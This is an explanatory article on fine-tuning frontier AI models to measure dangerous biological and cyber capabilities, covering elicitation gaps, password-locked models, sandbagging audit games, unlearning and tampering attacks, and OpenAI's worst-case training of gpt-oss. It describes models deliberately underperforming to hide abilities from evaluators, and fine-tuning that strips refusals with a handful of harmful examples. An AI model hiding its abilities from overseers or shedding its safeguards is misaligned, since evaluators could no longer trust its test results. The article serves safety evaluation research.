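# Fine-tuning frontier AI models to test for dangerous capabilities, and what developers disclose about it

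## What it means to fine-tune a model in order to test it

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Companies mostly do it for commercial reasons, for instance to make a general chatbot better at tax questions. Some evaluators also fine-tune models for safety tests. They train a model further in biology or hacking before measuring how much it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, so that the score is closer to the most help anyone could get from the model.

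Fine-tuning a model to test it is one of the methods that developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) use to check new models for abilities that could endanger the public. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account by the industry association Frontier Model Forum of its members' methods, lists the main subjects of this testing as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. Several developers have published a safety framework, which is a policy on capability thresholds, tests and safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Developers usually report test results in a system card (also called a model card or model report), published with the model. If a card does not mention fine-tuning,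 readers cannot tell from it whether the developer did any.

### Why the released model can score too low

The simplest test is to question the same version of the model that customers will get. That version can score low for reasons that have little to do with its knowledge.

Refusal is the most obvious of these. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 0.0 on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. The score reflects the model's refusal training and gives almost no information about what someone who got around the refusals would get from the model.

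A model may also lack tools. If it must answer from memory, it cannot look up a paper or run a program, though its eventual users may let it do both. And some low scores come from plain mistakes in the test set-up. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives the example of testing software that accidentally cuts off part of the task instructions. In another of its examples, the model hands in an answer without checking it, although it had plenty of its working allowance left. METR calls failures of this sort "spurious", and puts ethical refusals among them, because a small amount of training or a bug fix would remove them. It contrasts them with "real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, where nobody can point to an obvious fix. (METR says that it had not confirmed these categories by experiment and offers them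 as informed guesses.)

Fine-tuning can also give a model practice at a task. A model may know a good deal about software flaws and still do badly at a two-hour hacking exercise because nothing in its training resembled one. An evaluator who cannot train the model has to guess how much practice would help. In Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4*, one of the people who tested GPT-4 before its release explained that they had no means of fine-tuning it. Instead, they looked for errors they thought fine-tuning would remove and corrected those by hand as the model worked. The interviewee described some of this as a hack and hoped that evaluators would later just do the training.

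Capability elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do on a test, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator measured and the score a determined user could reach with the same model. Nobody can observe this gap directly, because nobody knows what the most determined user could reach. Evaluators can only raise their own score and argue about how much of the gap remains. For this reason, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI ability, holds that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about one testing configuration unless it describes the elicitation.

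### Four versions of one model

"The model" is a loose expression in this field. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, notes that the same model can exist in many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools and safeguards, and it counts the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards among those relevant to risk. For dangerous-capability tests, four versions are worth telling apart, from the weakest to the strongest:

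- The released model, with its refusals and whatever other safeguards customers will meet.
- The helpful-only model, which does not refuse harmful requests but has had no extra training in the dangerous field.
- The domain-fine-tuned model, which has had training to raise its ability across a field such as virology or offensive cybersecurity.
- The task-fine-tuned model, which has had training on tasks of the same kind as those in the test, though not on the test's own questions.

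This is the expected order, but clumsy fine-tuning can break it by making a model worse. METR therefore advises evaluators who have several fine-tuned versions to report the one that performs best. Evaluators can also easily violate the condition about the test's own questions by accident, and a model that has seen the answers will score high partly from memory.

Other writers divide the versions differently, which causes confusion. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes models before and after the developer has applied its safety measures, and argues that either result alone can mislead. This is close to the distinction between helpful-only and released models, but it does not address extra training in biology or hacking. Frontier Model Forum uses the term "low-refusal models", which it says may include further fine-tuning for the capabilities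 of concern. A reader therefore cannot tell from the label whether a model is helpful-only or domain-fine-tuned. OpenAI uses "malicious fine-tuning" (MFT) to mean fine-tuning a model as an attacker would, which covers both removing refusals and increasing dangerous capabilities.

### How the training works

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Given some text, it uses them to compute a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. To write, it picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Fine-tuning changes the weights to make some continuations more probable and others less.

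In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the evaluator starts with worked examples, each a question with a good answer. The training program runs an example through the model and records the probability the model gave to each word of the good answer. It then calculates a penalty, called the loss, by taking the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the model gave the right word a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3; at 0.5, it is 0.7. The program works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes all those changes at once. After many such steps, the model tends to answer in the manner of the examples, including on questions it has not seen.

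Reinforcement learning (RL) requires tasks and a way to score attempts, but not worked answers. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader, which may be a simple program, scores each attempt. In a hacking exercise, for instance, the program can check whether the model has found a secret string hidden on the target machine. The training program then changes the model's weights to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely, and the process repeats. OpenAI says this kind of training teaches its reasoning models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

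Developers often add a brake to RL, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write out what the ideal result then looks like. If $p_0(y|x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the brake, the trained model's probability is

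$$q(y|x) \propto p_0(y|x)\, \exp\left[R(x,y)/\beta\right].$$

In words, training multiplies the odds of rewarded answers by some factor. Some invented numbers give a feel for this. Let a right answer earn a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and set $\beta$ to 0.2, which makes the factor about 148. An original model that gets a certain question right 1% of the time will then get it right about 60% of the time. That is an enormous gain in the score from an ability that was there all along, just rarely on show. But had the original model been right one time in a million, the same training would bring it to only about one or two in ten thousand. RL of this kind amplifies what the model already sometimes does. (In practice it would do even less in that case, since a few thousand attempts would probably contain no success to reward.)

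### Scaffolds and repeated attempts

Evaluators can also raise scores without changing the model's weights, for example by using a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps. METR says a serious test must at least let the model reason before acting, give it a command line whose output it can read, and include some way of managing tasks too long for it to take in at once. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives its testers a checklist for designing prompts and scaffolds and fixing gross failures.

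Testers can also give a model several attempts at each task. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. The imaginary model above, which succeeds 1% of the time, would almost always fail a single-attempt test, but it would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. How much this helps an attacker depends on whether he can recognise the successful attempt. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can run all hundred attempts on his own copy and see which works, but finding the one sound laboratory protocol among a hundred would require experiments.

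These methods supplement fine-tuning, and neither can substitute for the other. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) points out that fine-tuning a model does not estimate how much it would gain from tools, a scaffold, or a very large training run that taught it new abilities.

### Benchmarks and thresholds

Evaluators cannot test a model by having it help release a pathogen, so they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or exercises that stand in for the real harm. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, divides the procedure into four steps. The developer specifies the harm it wants to bound, constructs a "proxy task" that resembles the harm or contains its easier parts, elicits the best performance it can from the model on that task, and extrapolates from that performance to the harm.

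People who extrapolate from a written test to laboratory work can badly overestimate how much a model helps. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by CSIS, a Washington research institute, compares two biology results. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the several stages of the work.

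Thresholds are also hard to connect to test scores, because developers define them in terms of harm. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI's "High" level for biology requires that a model give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. No particular quiz score corresponds to that level of help, but developers can choose a score below which they consider the danger ruled out. The Frontier Model Forum mentions the performance of PhD-level experts as a natural choice, because if a novice using the model does much worse than an expert on a necessary skill, the lack of that skill is still a barrier to causing harm.

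The argument therefore depends on the low scores. A high score on a stand-in task proves little about real harm, and usually leads to more testing or to precautionary safeguards. A low score allows a developer to go ahead without either, so a score that is low because of poor elicitation is the more serious error. Scores can also be too high. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) observes that any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark can also be trained for, so benchmarks can overstate a model's abilities. Task-specific fine-tuning trains for the task deliberately, and a good result afterwards may reflect skill at the test exercise more than ability in the wider field.

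### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented. A developer has a 100-question biology test and has decided that a score of 55 or more will cross its threshold. It tests three versions of the same model.

| Version | Refused | Right | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 60 | 20 | 35 below |
| Helpful-only | 0 | 45 | 10 below |
| Fine-tuned on biology | 0 | 60 | 5 above |

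A developer that tested only the released model would report a wide margin of safety. If it tested the helpful-only model, it would report a narrower margin but reach the same conclusion. It would reach a different conclusion only if it tested the fine-tuned version.

Leaving the refused questions out of the count does not reliably correct for refusals. The released model got 20 of the 40 questions it answered right, or 50%, but the helpful-only version, which answers all 100, gets 45%. The correction gives too high a score here because the 60 questions that the released model refuses happen to be harder than the rest. (If the other answers stay the same, the helpful-only version gets 25 of those 60 right.) The refused questions could just as well have been easier than the rest, in which case the correction would have given too low a score.

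A score of 60 is the best this developer managed, but someone with better data or more patience might reach 70. If 60 were the maximum, the elicitation gap would be 40 points for the released version and 15 for the helpful-only one. A higher maximum would widen both gaps. The score is also subject to sampling error, because 60 correct answers out of 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 70%. The fine-tuned result is therefore a reason to treat the threshold as possibly crossed and to test further.

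### Three things fine-tuning can do

The 40-point gap between the released and fine-tuned versions has more than one cause, and much argument about fine-tuning tests comes from treating these causes as one.

The first 25 points came from removing refusals, which adds no knowledge of biology and can take very little data. A policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) reports that fine-tuning on just 10 harmful examples caused ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to respond to most harmful prompts. Both models are several generations old, so the result is no guide to current safeguards. Refusals can also weaken unintentionally. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that adapting a model to a user's task or preferred style can compromise its safety.

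The other 15 points could be ability that was already present and that training made reliable, like the answer that went from 1% to 60%. Or the training could have taught the model something new. The score does not tell which, and neither does the training method. Li and Liu argue against the common view that SFT merely brings out what a model has while RL discovers new things. SFT on the worked answers of a stronger model can pass on behaviour that the weaker one would never have produced, and RL with a strong brake may do no more than amplify. Their proposed dividing line is what the model could practically produce before training, within a finite budget of attempts. In the example, the developer could go back to the helpful-only model and let it try the 15 questions fifty times each. If it gets most of them right now and then, the fine-tuning mainly brought out existing ability. If it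 never does, teaching becomes the likelier explanation, though a more elaborate search might still have found the answers. (On multiple-choice questions the check is nearly useless, since fifty guesses will hit almost anything.)

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal measure. It takes the model's loss on each training example just before the model learns from that example, subtracts the finished model's loss on new examples, and adds up the differences. The total estimates how much generally useful information training has added to the weights. Training on random labels gives a total near zero, as it should, because there is nothing general to learn. The paper is theoretical and uses toy models, so it offers a way to think about the distinction more than a test that evaluators could already apply to a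 virology result.

Whether fine-tuning brings out a latent ability or teaches a new one hardly matters for a worst-case score, but it matters for who could reach that score. Donoway and colleagues note that bringing out a latent ability may take very little data and computing power, which puts it within reach of people with limited resources, whereas teaching a new ability faces a higher and more predictable barrier. The two cases can look identical before training. If the 15 points depended on a private set of problems that a dozen virologists spent months writing, the developer has learned what a model can do with those problems, but not whether an attacker could assemble anything comparable.

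### Open weights and closed models

The case for testing fine-tuned versions is clearest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and fine-tune. The developer cannot stop a downloader from removing the model's refusals or training it on virology, and cannot recall the model after release. Redwood Research adds that evaluators can stand in for a human adversary if they are at least as skilled and well staffed, but not for the whole research community over the following years. Fine-tuning and scaffolding methods published after the release will work on the old model too. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat its tests as methods improve and respond to what it finds.

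That is an advantage of closed models, but it lasts only as long as the weights stay with the developer. METR recommends testing with enhancements partly because someone might steal the model or the developer's own employees might modify it, and the EU code lists leakage and theft of a model among the sources of systemic risk. METR accepts that fine-tuning by outsiders is not a concern where there are strong guarantees against theft, although clever prompts and tools still are. Even then, an outside evaluator may suspect that a developer has tuned a model to fail a test's particular tasks while keeping the underlying ability, and METR also supports active elicitation because it makes this harder to hide.

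People can also fine-tune a closed model without stealing its weights, because some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies the examples, and the developer trains a private version but keeps the weights. The Stanford brief covered ChatGPT-3.5, a closed model offered this way, and found that no mitigation available at the time could guarantee against harmful customisation.

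Developers also make specialised versions themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that companies underestimate their models' risks if they do not test versions specially trained in a dangerous ability. A commenter objected that a model's most capable version does not exist at release, because people keep building better scaffolds and fine-tuned versions afterwards. Adler largely agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have a version specialised for a field in-house and do not seem to test it. He was relying on public reports, which would not include tests that a company ran but did not publish.

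## Does fine-tuning show the most a model can do? The argument and the controlled experiments

Suppose a developer fine-tunes its model on biology, tests it and still gets a low score. It would like to conclude that an attacker could not get much help from the model either. The conclusion needs three premises:

1. If the model has the ability, fine-tuning will bring it out.
2. The evaluator tries at least as hard as the attacker would, with skills and data at least as good.
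3. The test measures the ability that the attacker needs.

If all three hold, the low score is evidence that the ability is out of the attacker's reach. Otherwise, a model can score low and still be dangerous.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made an early version of this argument in 2023, and Redwood Research later analysed it in more detail. The argument is that a model that only answers test questions can do badly, perhaps even on purpose, and nothing in the test corrects it, whereas fine-tuning on the same kind of task penalises every poor answer. The argument is strongest when the evaluator draws the training examples and the test questions at random from one pool.

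*The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the first premise in a stronger form. (Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability.) The hypothesis is that if a model can do a task, and people can check whether it has done it, they can use existing training techniques to get the model to do it. The hypothesis allows for rare exceptions and excludes models far beyond human ability. In the essay's example, evaluators don't know how to hack a computer, but they know that only a successful hacker could make a blue banana appear on it. They can reward the model for making the banana appear without understanding the hack.

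Redwood Research splits the first premise into two steps. First, whatever makes the model do badly on the test must also make it do badly on the training tasks, or the training has nothing to correct. Second, the training must correct the problem. Experiments have found failures at both steps.

### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers cannot check whether fine-tuning finds all of an ordinary model's hidden abilities, because nobody has a list of them. They therefore build models in which they have hidden an ability themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained capable models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a specific sentence, the password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model, usually one with 1 billion parameters. They then used fine-tuning to try to recover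 the good answers without the password.

The score with the password gives them a known ceiling, so it is possible to say what share of the hidden ability the training recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{locked}}}{s_{\text{password}} - s_{\text{locked}}}.$$

If a hypothetical model scores 10% when locked, 50% with the password and 46% after fine-tuning, the training has recovered 36 of the 40 missing percentage points, or 90%.

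The main experiments tested models on four tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining why a piece of code was wrong, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. For programs and mathematics, training many times on a single worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise, whereas a whole program shows the model a good deal about what the evaluator wants.

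Training a locked model on 512 examples from one area of mathematics usually restored its performance in the other areas as fully as training on examples from all of them. This mostly worked even when each area had its own password, although on MMLU it varied by subject. An evaluator who can find good examples for only part of a field might therefore still learn something about the model's abilities in the rest of it.

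Some of this success could come from locks that are unusually easy to remove. To check, the team fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's answers, which should not have helped, but scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. They estimate that this explains only a small part of the recovery. They also trained tiny models on a toy problem with the lock present from the start of training, and needed two to four times as much data to unlock them. That is still a small number of examples, but it suggests that a lock added at the end of training, as in the main experiments, is easier to undo than some natural failures would be.

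### Where training missed the ability

Greenblatt and colleagues also found conditions under which fine-tuning fell short, and all of them could easily occur in a test for dangerous capabilities.

Fine-tuning worked less well when the examples were poor. After training on answers written by Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models were better than Llama-7B but often well below what they could do with the password. More examples of the same quality did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, for which the company fine-tuned on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Training a model to imitate examples worse than it could produce itself may teach it to perform only at the level of those examples.

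On the task of explaining faulty code, the examples were correct, but the fine-tuned models still did much worse than they did with the password. The gap closed when the team trained on answers from the model's own unlocked version, so it seems the locked model could not imitate the reference answers well. A real evaluator would have no unlocked version to supply those answers, and might well have mistaken the lower score for the model's limit.

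For cases where nobody has good examples, the team tried reinforcement learning. In one method, expert iteration, they collected 640 answers, trained the model on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code explanation. It did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model whose attempts were rarely good enough to reward. Training first on a few mediocre examples and then switching to reinforcement learning often helped.

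Redwood Research describes other ways that fine-tuning could fail to show a model's full ability, which these experiments could not have detected. It calls them "boring" because they involve no scheming by the model. A model may do a task best in a way that no human would. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research exercises, AI agents checked their current score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training an agent to imitate the humans might make it worse. A future model might also learn on the job over weeks, using methods that emerged by accident in its training and that developers do not know how to train directly. In principle, a very capable model might resist training on purpose, but Redwood is more worried about the boring failures.

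### An adversary who hides the ability well

In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, the same team hid the abilities and looked for them. Later researchers have made the hiding harder to undo or had someone else do the hiding.

Hofstätter and colleagues, in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), built two kinds of test model, one locked with a password and one made with a technique called circuit breaking. A later paper by other researchers, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), uses both kinds to compare ways of recovering hidden abilities. It describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely used method, and as a strong one that needs few correct examples.

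In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from UK AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI turned the exercise into a contest. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two, named Cedar and Oak, would underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the red team gave some of them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A blue team of about the same size then had to say which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

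In the first phase the blue team could read transcripts, try out prompts and inspect the models' internal activity, but could not train anything. After 160 hours they were right about only one of the five models. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly concluded that all three honest models were sandbagging. Prompting had misled them, because quite random prompts sometimes raised the honest models' scores as much as they raised the sandbaggers' scores.

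In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. For each test, they took one successful transcript from a stronger model, Claude, and trained each model on it many times. Cedar's scores jumped on the tests where it had been underperforming, and always rose above what it scored with the password. The blue team confidently identified Cedar but still missed Oak, which underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises, because they ran out of time to set up training for tasks that involve tools. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one transcript, and its hacking score rose by about 35 percentage points. Supplying the password raised it by only 13 points, so the training seems to have done more than stop Oak from hiding its ability.

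When the blue team fine-tuned Oak on other tasks, its hacking score did not move. Oak did those tasks more or less honestly, so the training had no underperformance to correct. The same approach worked on Cedar, where training on a single transcript on science questions raised the hacking score by 17 points. Cedar underperformed on many tests, so training on one of them worked against a habit that affected the others. These results qualify the finding by Greenblatt and colleagues that recovery spreads from one subject to another, since their models had locks on all the subjects.

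Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers fine-tune on the same kind of task as those in the test. General training in biology may leave a narrow weakness in virology untouched, whether that weakness arose by design or by accident. Redwood Research makes a similar point about small collections of tasks. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains the model on five of them, the model could still fail one of the other five for a reason that never came up in training.

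In the contest, the blue team trained the models to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but scores on most tests also fell. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had recovered hidden performance with this sort of training, though Taylor and colleagues note that such studies often used training data much closer to the tests. A developer cannot assume that a helpful-only model is showing everything it can do just because it has stopped refusing.

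This evidence comes from two sandbagging models, both deliberately built from Llama-3.3-70B to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden abilities may be easier to recover from password-locked models than from a model that underperforms without being built to. Their tests also had clear right answers, unlike much of the work of building a weapon.

### Knowledge that developers tried to remove

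Developers can also try to train dangerous knowledge out of a model, which is called unlearning. If unlearning worked, it would be a good reason to expect low scores after fine-tuning. To test how well it works, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions of the model during the process for each method and added one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

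Then they attacked every model in eleven ways. Five changed only the prompt. The other six, which they call model tampering, changed the model's weights or its internal activity while it ran. Fine-tuning is one form of tampering. For some of the models, the table gives the share of questions answered correctly. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
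|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who had tried only prompts on the Representation Rerouting model would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Prompts brought back 2 of the 44 lost points (about 5%), while tampering brought back 40 (about 91%). Che and colleagues limited all their fine-tuning to 16 training steps and at most 128 examples, but still recovered more than 30 points from every method that had left the model working well. A single step raised the score by over 25 points for six of the eight methods.

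The Tamper Attack Resistance model is an apparent exception. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score by more than 10 points, but unlearning had damaged the model so badly that it often struggled to write fluently. On a test of long written answers, it scored 0.12, against 0.78 for the original. An evaluator can therefore conclude little from a low score after fine-tuning without also checking that the model can still do ordinary tasks.

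The same experiments are also relevant to closed models, which most attackers can only prompt. Che and colleagues argue that if fine-tuning usually gets at least as much out of a model as the best prompt does, then a fine-tuning test gives a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve, including prompts nobody has thought of yet. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and matched or beat a private UK AISI attack on 60.

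That is a good record, but the table has a counterexample. On the original model, which had unlearned nothing, the best prompt attack scored higher (75%) than the best tampering attack (71%). Evaluators who want the highest score they can get should therefore try both. All of these models also derive from one fairly small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

### How little training it takes

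*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) tests how small a change to a model can still bring out an ability. The researchers compare a model that has had only general training with the same model after full fine-tuning on a task. They then train only a few randomly chosen parameters and measure how much of the gain in score from full fine-tuning they still get.

Between 10 and 100 parameters could recover up to half of the difference, and thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. The pattern held across several families and sizes of model, including reasoning models. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 10,000 is about one in 700,000. Such a small change can hardly add a course's worth of knowledge about chemistry or programming, so most of what the improved score depends on must have been in the model already.

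*Bits That Count* (2026) instead measures the information in the training data, using excess description length, which Donoway and colleagues had worked out for toy models. The results are similar for real models and tasks. If a model already has an ability, a few bits of information from a single example can be enough for it to reach much of its best performance. Teaching a model a new ability takes orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable score. Controlled experiments indicate that this difference depends on what the model had already learned.

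These results make the first premise more believable for abilities that the model already has. If so little data can elicit an ability, then a competent fine-tuning run that uses good examples and still fails suggests that the model lacks the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that they had trained their models to be good at the tasks whose answers they then hid, which probably made the good answers unusually easy to bring back. An ability that a model learned from a few scattered documents could take more data to elicit.

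An evaluator learns little from low-effort elicitation about what an attacker could teach the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, studies models that never learned the dangerous material, so an attacker would have to supply it. They filtered text on biological threats out of the training data and then trained models from scratch. Those models resisted far more fine-tuning on biological-threat text than models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed. They could still use the information when it was in the prompt, so an attacker who already has the right documents might not need to train the model.

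An evaluator looking for suppressed knowledge may need only a few dozen good examples. To test whether an attacker could add missing knowledge, the evaluator has to assemble about as much material as the attacker would and train for about as long. If a short run fails, that is good evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, but an attacker might still be able to add it with more material and longer training.

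### Specifying the attacker

How much training is enough thus depends on who the attacker is, and developers often leave that vague. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that they write it down before they test. The work began as a master's project at Tsinghua University and describes an attacker by six attributes:

- Technical sophistication.
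- Prior knowledge of the field, for example of virology.
- Organisational capacity.
- Operational infrastructure.
- Money.
- The time available.

Each attribute has several levels, which Zhang bases on research into terrorism, biosecurity and computer security. The model for this is the clinical trial, where researchers state in advance what they will measure so that they cannot adjust the question to suit the answer. A developer that named its attacker only after seeing the scores could always pick one who would have failed. (OpenAI also worked from an assumed attacker in its worst-case training of gpt-oss.)

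Training data doesn't have its own heading among the six, but it probably should for fine-tuning, because the results of the password experiments depended so much on the quality of the examples. An attacker with few resources and a single excellent set of laboratory notes might do better than one with plenty of money and machines but only mediocre examples, who might get stuck where the models trained on Llama-7B's answers did.

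Once evaluators have described the attackers they are concerned about, they can compare the red team's labour and skill with the attackers'. Redwood Research imagines a red team of a hundred full-time contractors. It would outnumber any likely group of lone terrorists, and each member would probably be more skilled, so if the red team failed at a task, the terrorists would probably fail too. The same red team would be a poor proxy for a government laboratory. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction.

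How much a low score after fine-tuning shows depends on the attacker. Suppose a developer spends three weeks fine-tuning its model on published papers and 2,000 questions written by hired virologists, and the score stays low. That would be strong evidence that two biology graduates with $20,000, six months and no experience of training models could not raise the score either, since the developer had better data and far more skill. It would be much weaker evidence about a state programme with fifty staff, no deadline and its own unpublished laboratory records, which the developer never saw.

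Evaluators also run out of time. In the sandbagging contest, the blue team had a method that would have exposed Oak but did not get round to using it. Developers test before a release date, often on many subjects at once, while people who download an open-weight model have no such deadline.

### Whether the test measures the right ability

The experiments on hidden abilities provide almost no evidence on the third premise. In each of them, the researchers hid a model's performance on a test and then measured its performance on the same test, so they did not examine whether the test stood for anything else. That is reasonable for studying elicitation, but it means that the good results for fine-tuning do not support claims about real harm.

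The sandbagging contest also showed that training can teach a model the test exercise and little else. Training on one transcript of a won game of tic-tac-toe raised most models' scores on that game to nearly 100%. The opponent always made the same moves, so a model could win every time by repeating the moves in the example, but it would have had no advantage against a different opponent. Taylor and colleagues noticed this because tic-tac-toe is simple. A similar shortcut would be much harder to spot in a long, automatically scored laboratory-planning exercise.

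A shortcut of this kind makes the score too high. A score can also be too low because the test leaves out something the attacker would use. WMDP-Bio consists of multiple-choice questions, and a model that does poorly on them might still be good at working out why an experiment has failed. No amount of fine-tuning on the questions would reveal this. The evaluator would need to test troubleshooting and, if that score was also low, fine-tune for it too.

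A low score on one necessary skill can still be enough to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability, as the Frontier Model Forum's comparison with experts assumes. This argument holds only if there is no way to do the task without that skill. Developers need experts in the field to judge this, because the score doesn't measure it.

### How much a low score should change anyone's mind

A little arithmetic shows how the value of a low score depends on the effort behind it. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that the dangerous ability is within the attacker's reach. Let $s$ be the chance that the evaluator's training and test would reveal the ability if it is. Assume for simplicity that a model without the ability always scores low. After a low score, the probability that the ability is within reach is

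$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 30%. An evaluator who questions only a released model that refuses nearly everything might have a 5% chance of revealing the ability, so a low score reduces the probability that the model has it only to about 29%. After a low-effort fine-tuning run with a 50% chance of revealing the ability, a low score reduces that probability to about 18%. After a thorough run with a 90% chance, it falls to about 4%. The same low score would therefore be close to worthless from the first evaluator and quite informative from the third. The probability reaches zero only if $s$ is exactly 1, which no evaluator could establish.

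Evaluators can't observe $s$ directly, but they can get some idea of it by hiding an ability in a copy of their own model, as Greenblatt and colleagues did, and seeing whether their procedure recovers it. Redwood Research points out that this check can only cover performance somebody has already seen. Evaluators can't hide an ability that no one has managed to bring out.

Evaluators can also check whether more training still raises the score. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, the model has not reached its limit. A score that has levelled off is stronger evidence of the limit, but the models trained on Llama-7B's answers also levelled off, some of them far below what they could do. The quality of those answers limited the scores, and a different set of examples would have given a different plateau.

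The first premise is fairly well supported for abilities that a model already has, if the examples are good and resemble the test. It fails often enough when the examples are weak, or when RL starts from a model that has almost no chance of succeeding, that evaluators should say which conditions they worked under. The second premise can hold for an amateur and fail for a government in the same experiment, so it means nothing until the developer specifies an attacker. The experiments on hidden abilities don't support the third premise, which has to be justified by knowledge of biology or hacking. Zhang reports that David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper on the password experiments, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. A careful fine-tuning test can still give evidence that some dangers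 are much less likely, and how much less depends on what the evaluator did and which attackers they were worried about.

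## OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss in biology

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues trained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable in biology as they could make it. They also trained a copy in hacking, but its performance there improved very little. They wanted to know how the model would compare with existing ones after a skilled attacker had modified it, and how much its scores could rise with better elicitation once OpenAI no longer controlled it.

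The threshold was OpenAI's "High" level for biology, at which a model would meaningfully help novices. OpenAI had begun to treat ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025. It had judged o3, an earlier closed model, to be below that level, so it used o3 as the main comparison for gpt-oss.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect data on the dangerous subject, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. The attacker can't build a comparable model from scratch, so he downloads gpt-oss and trains it further.

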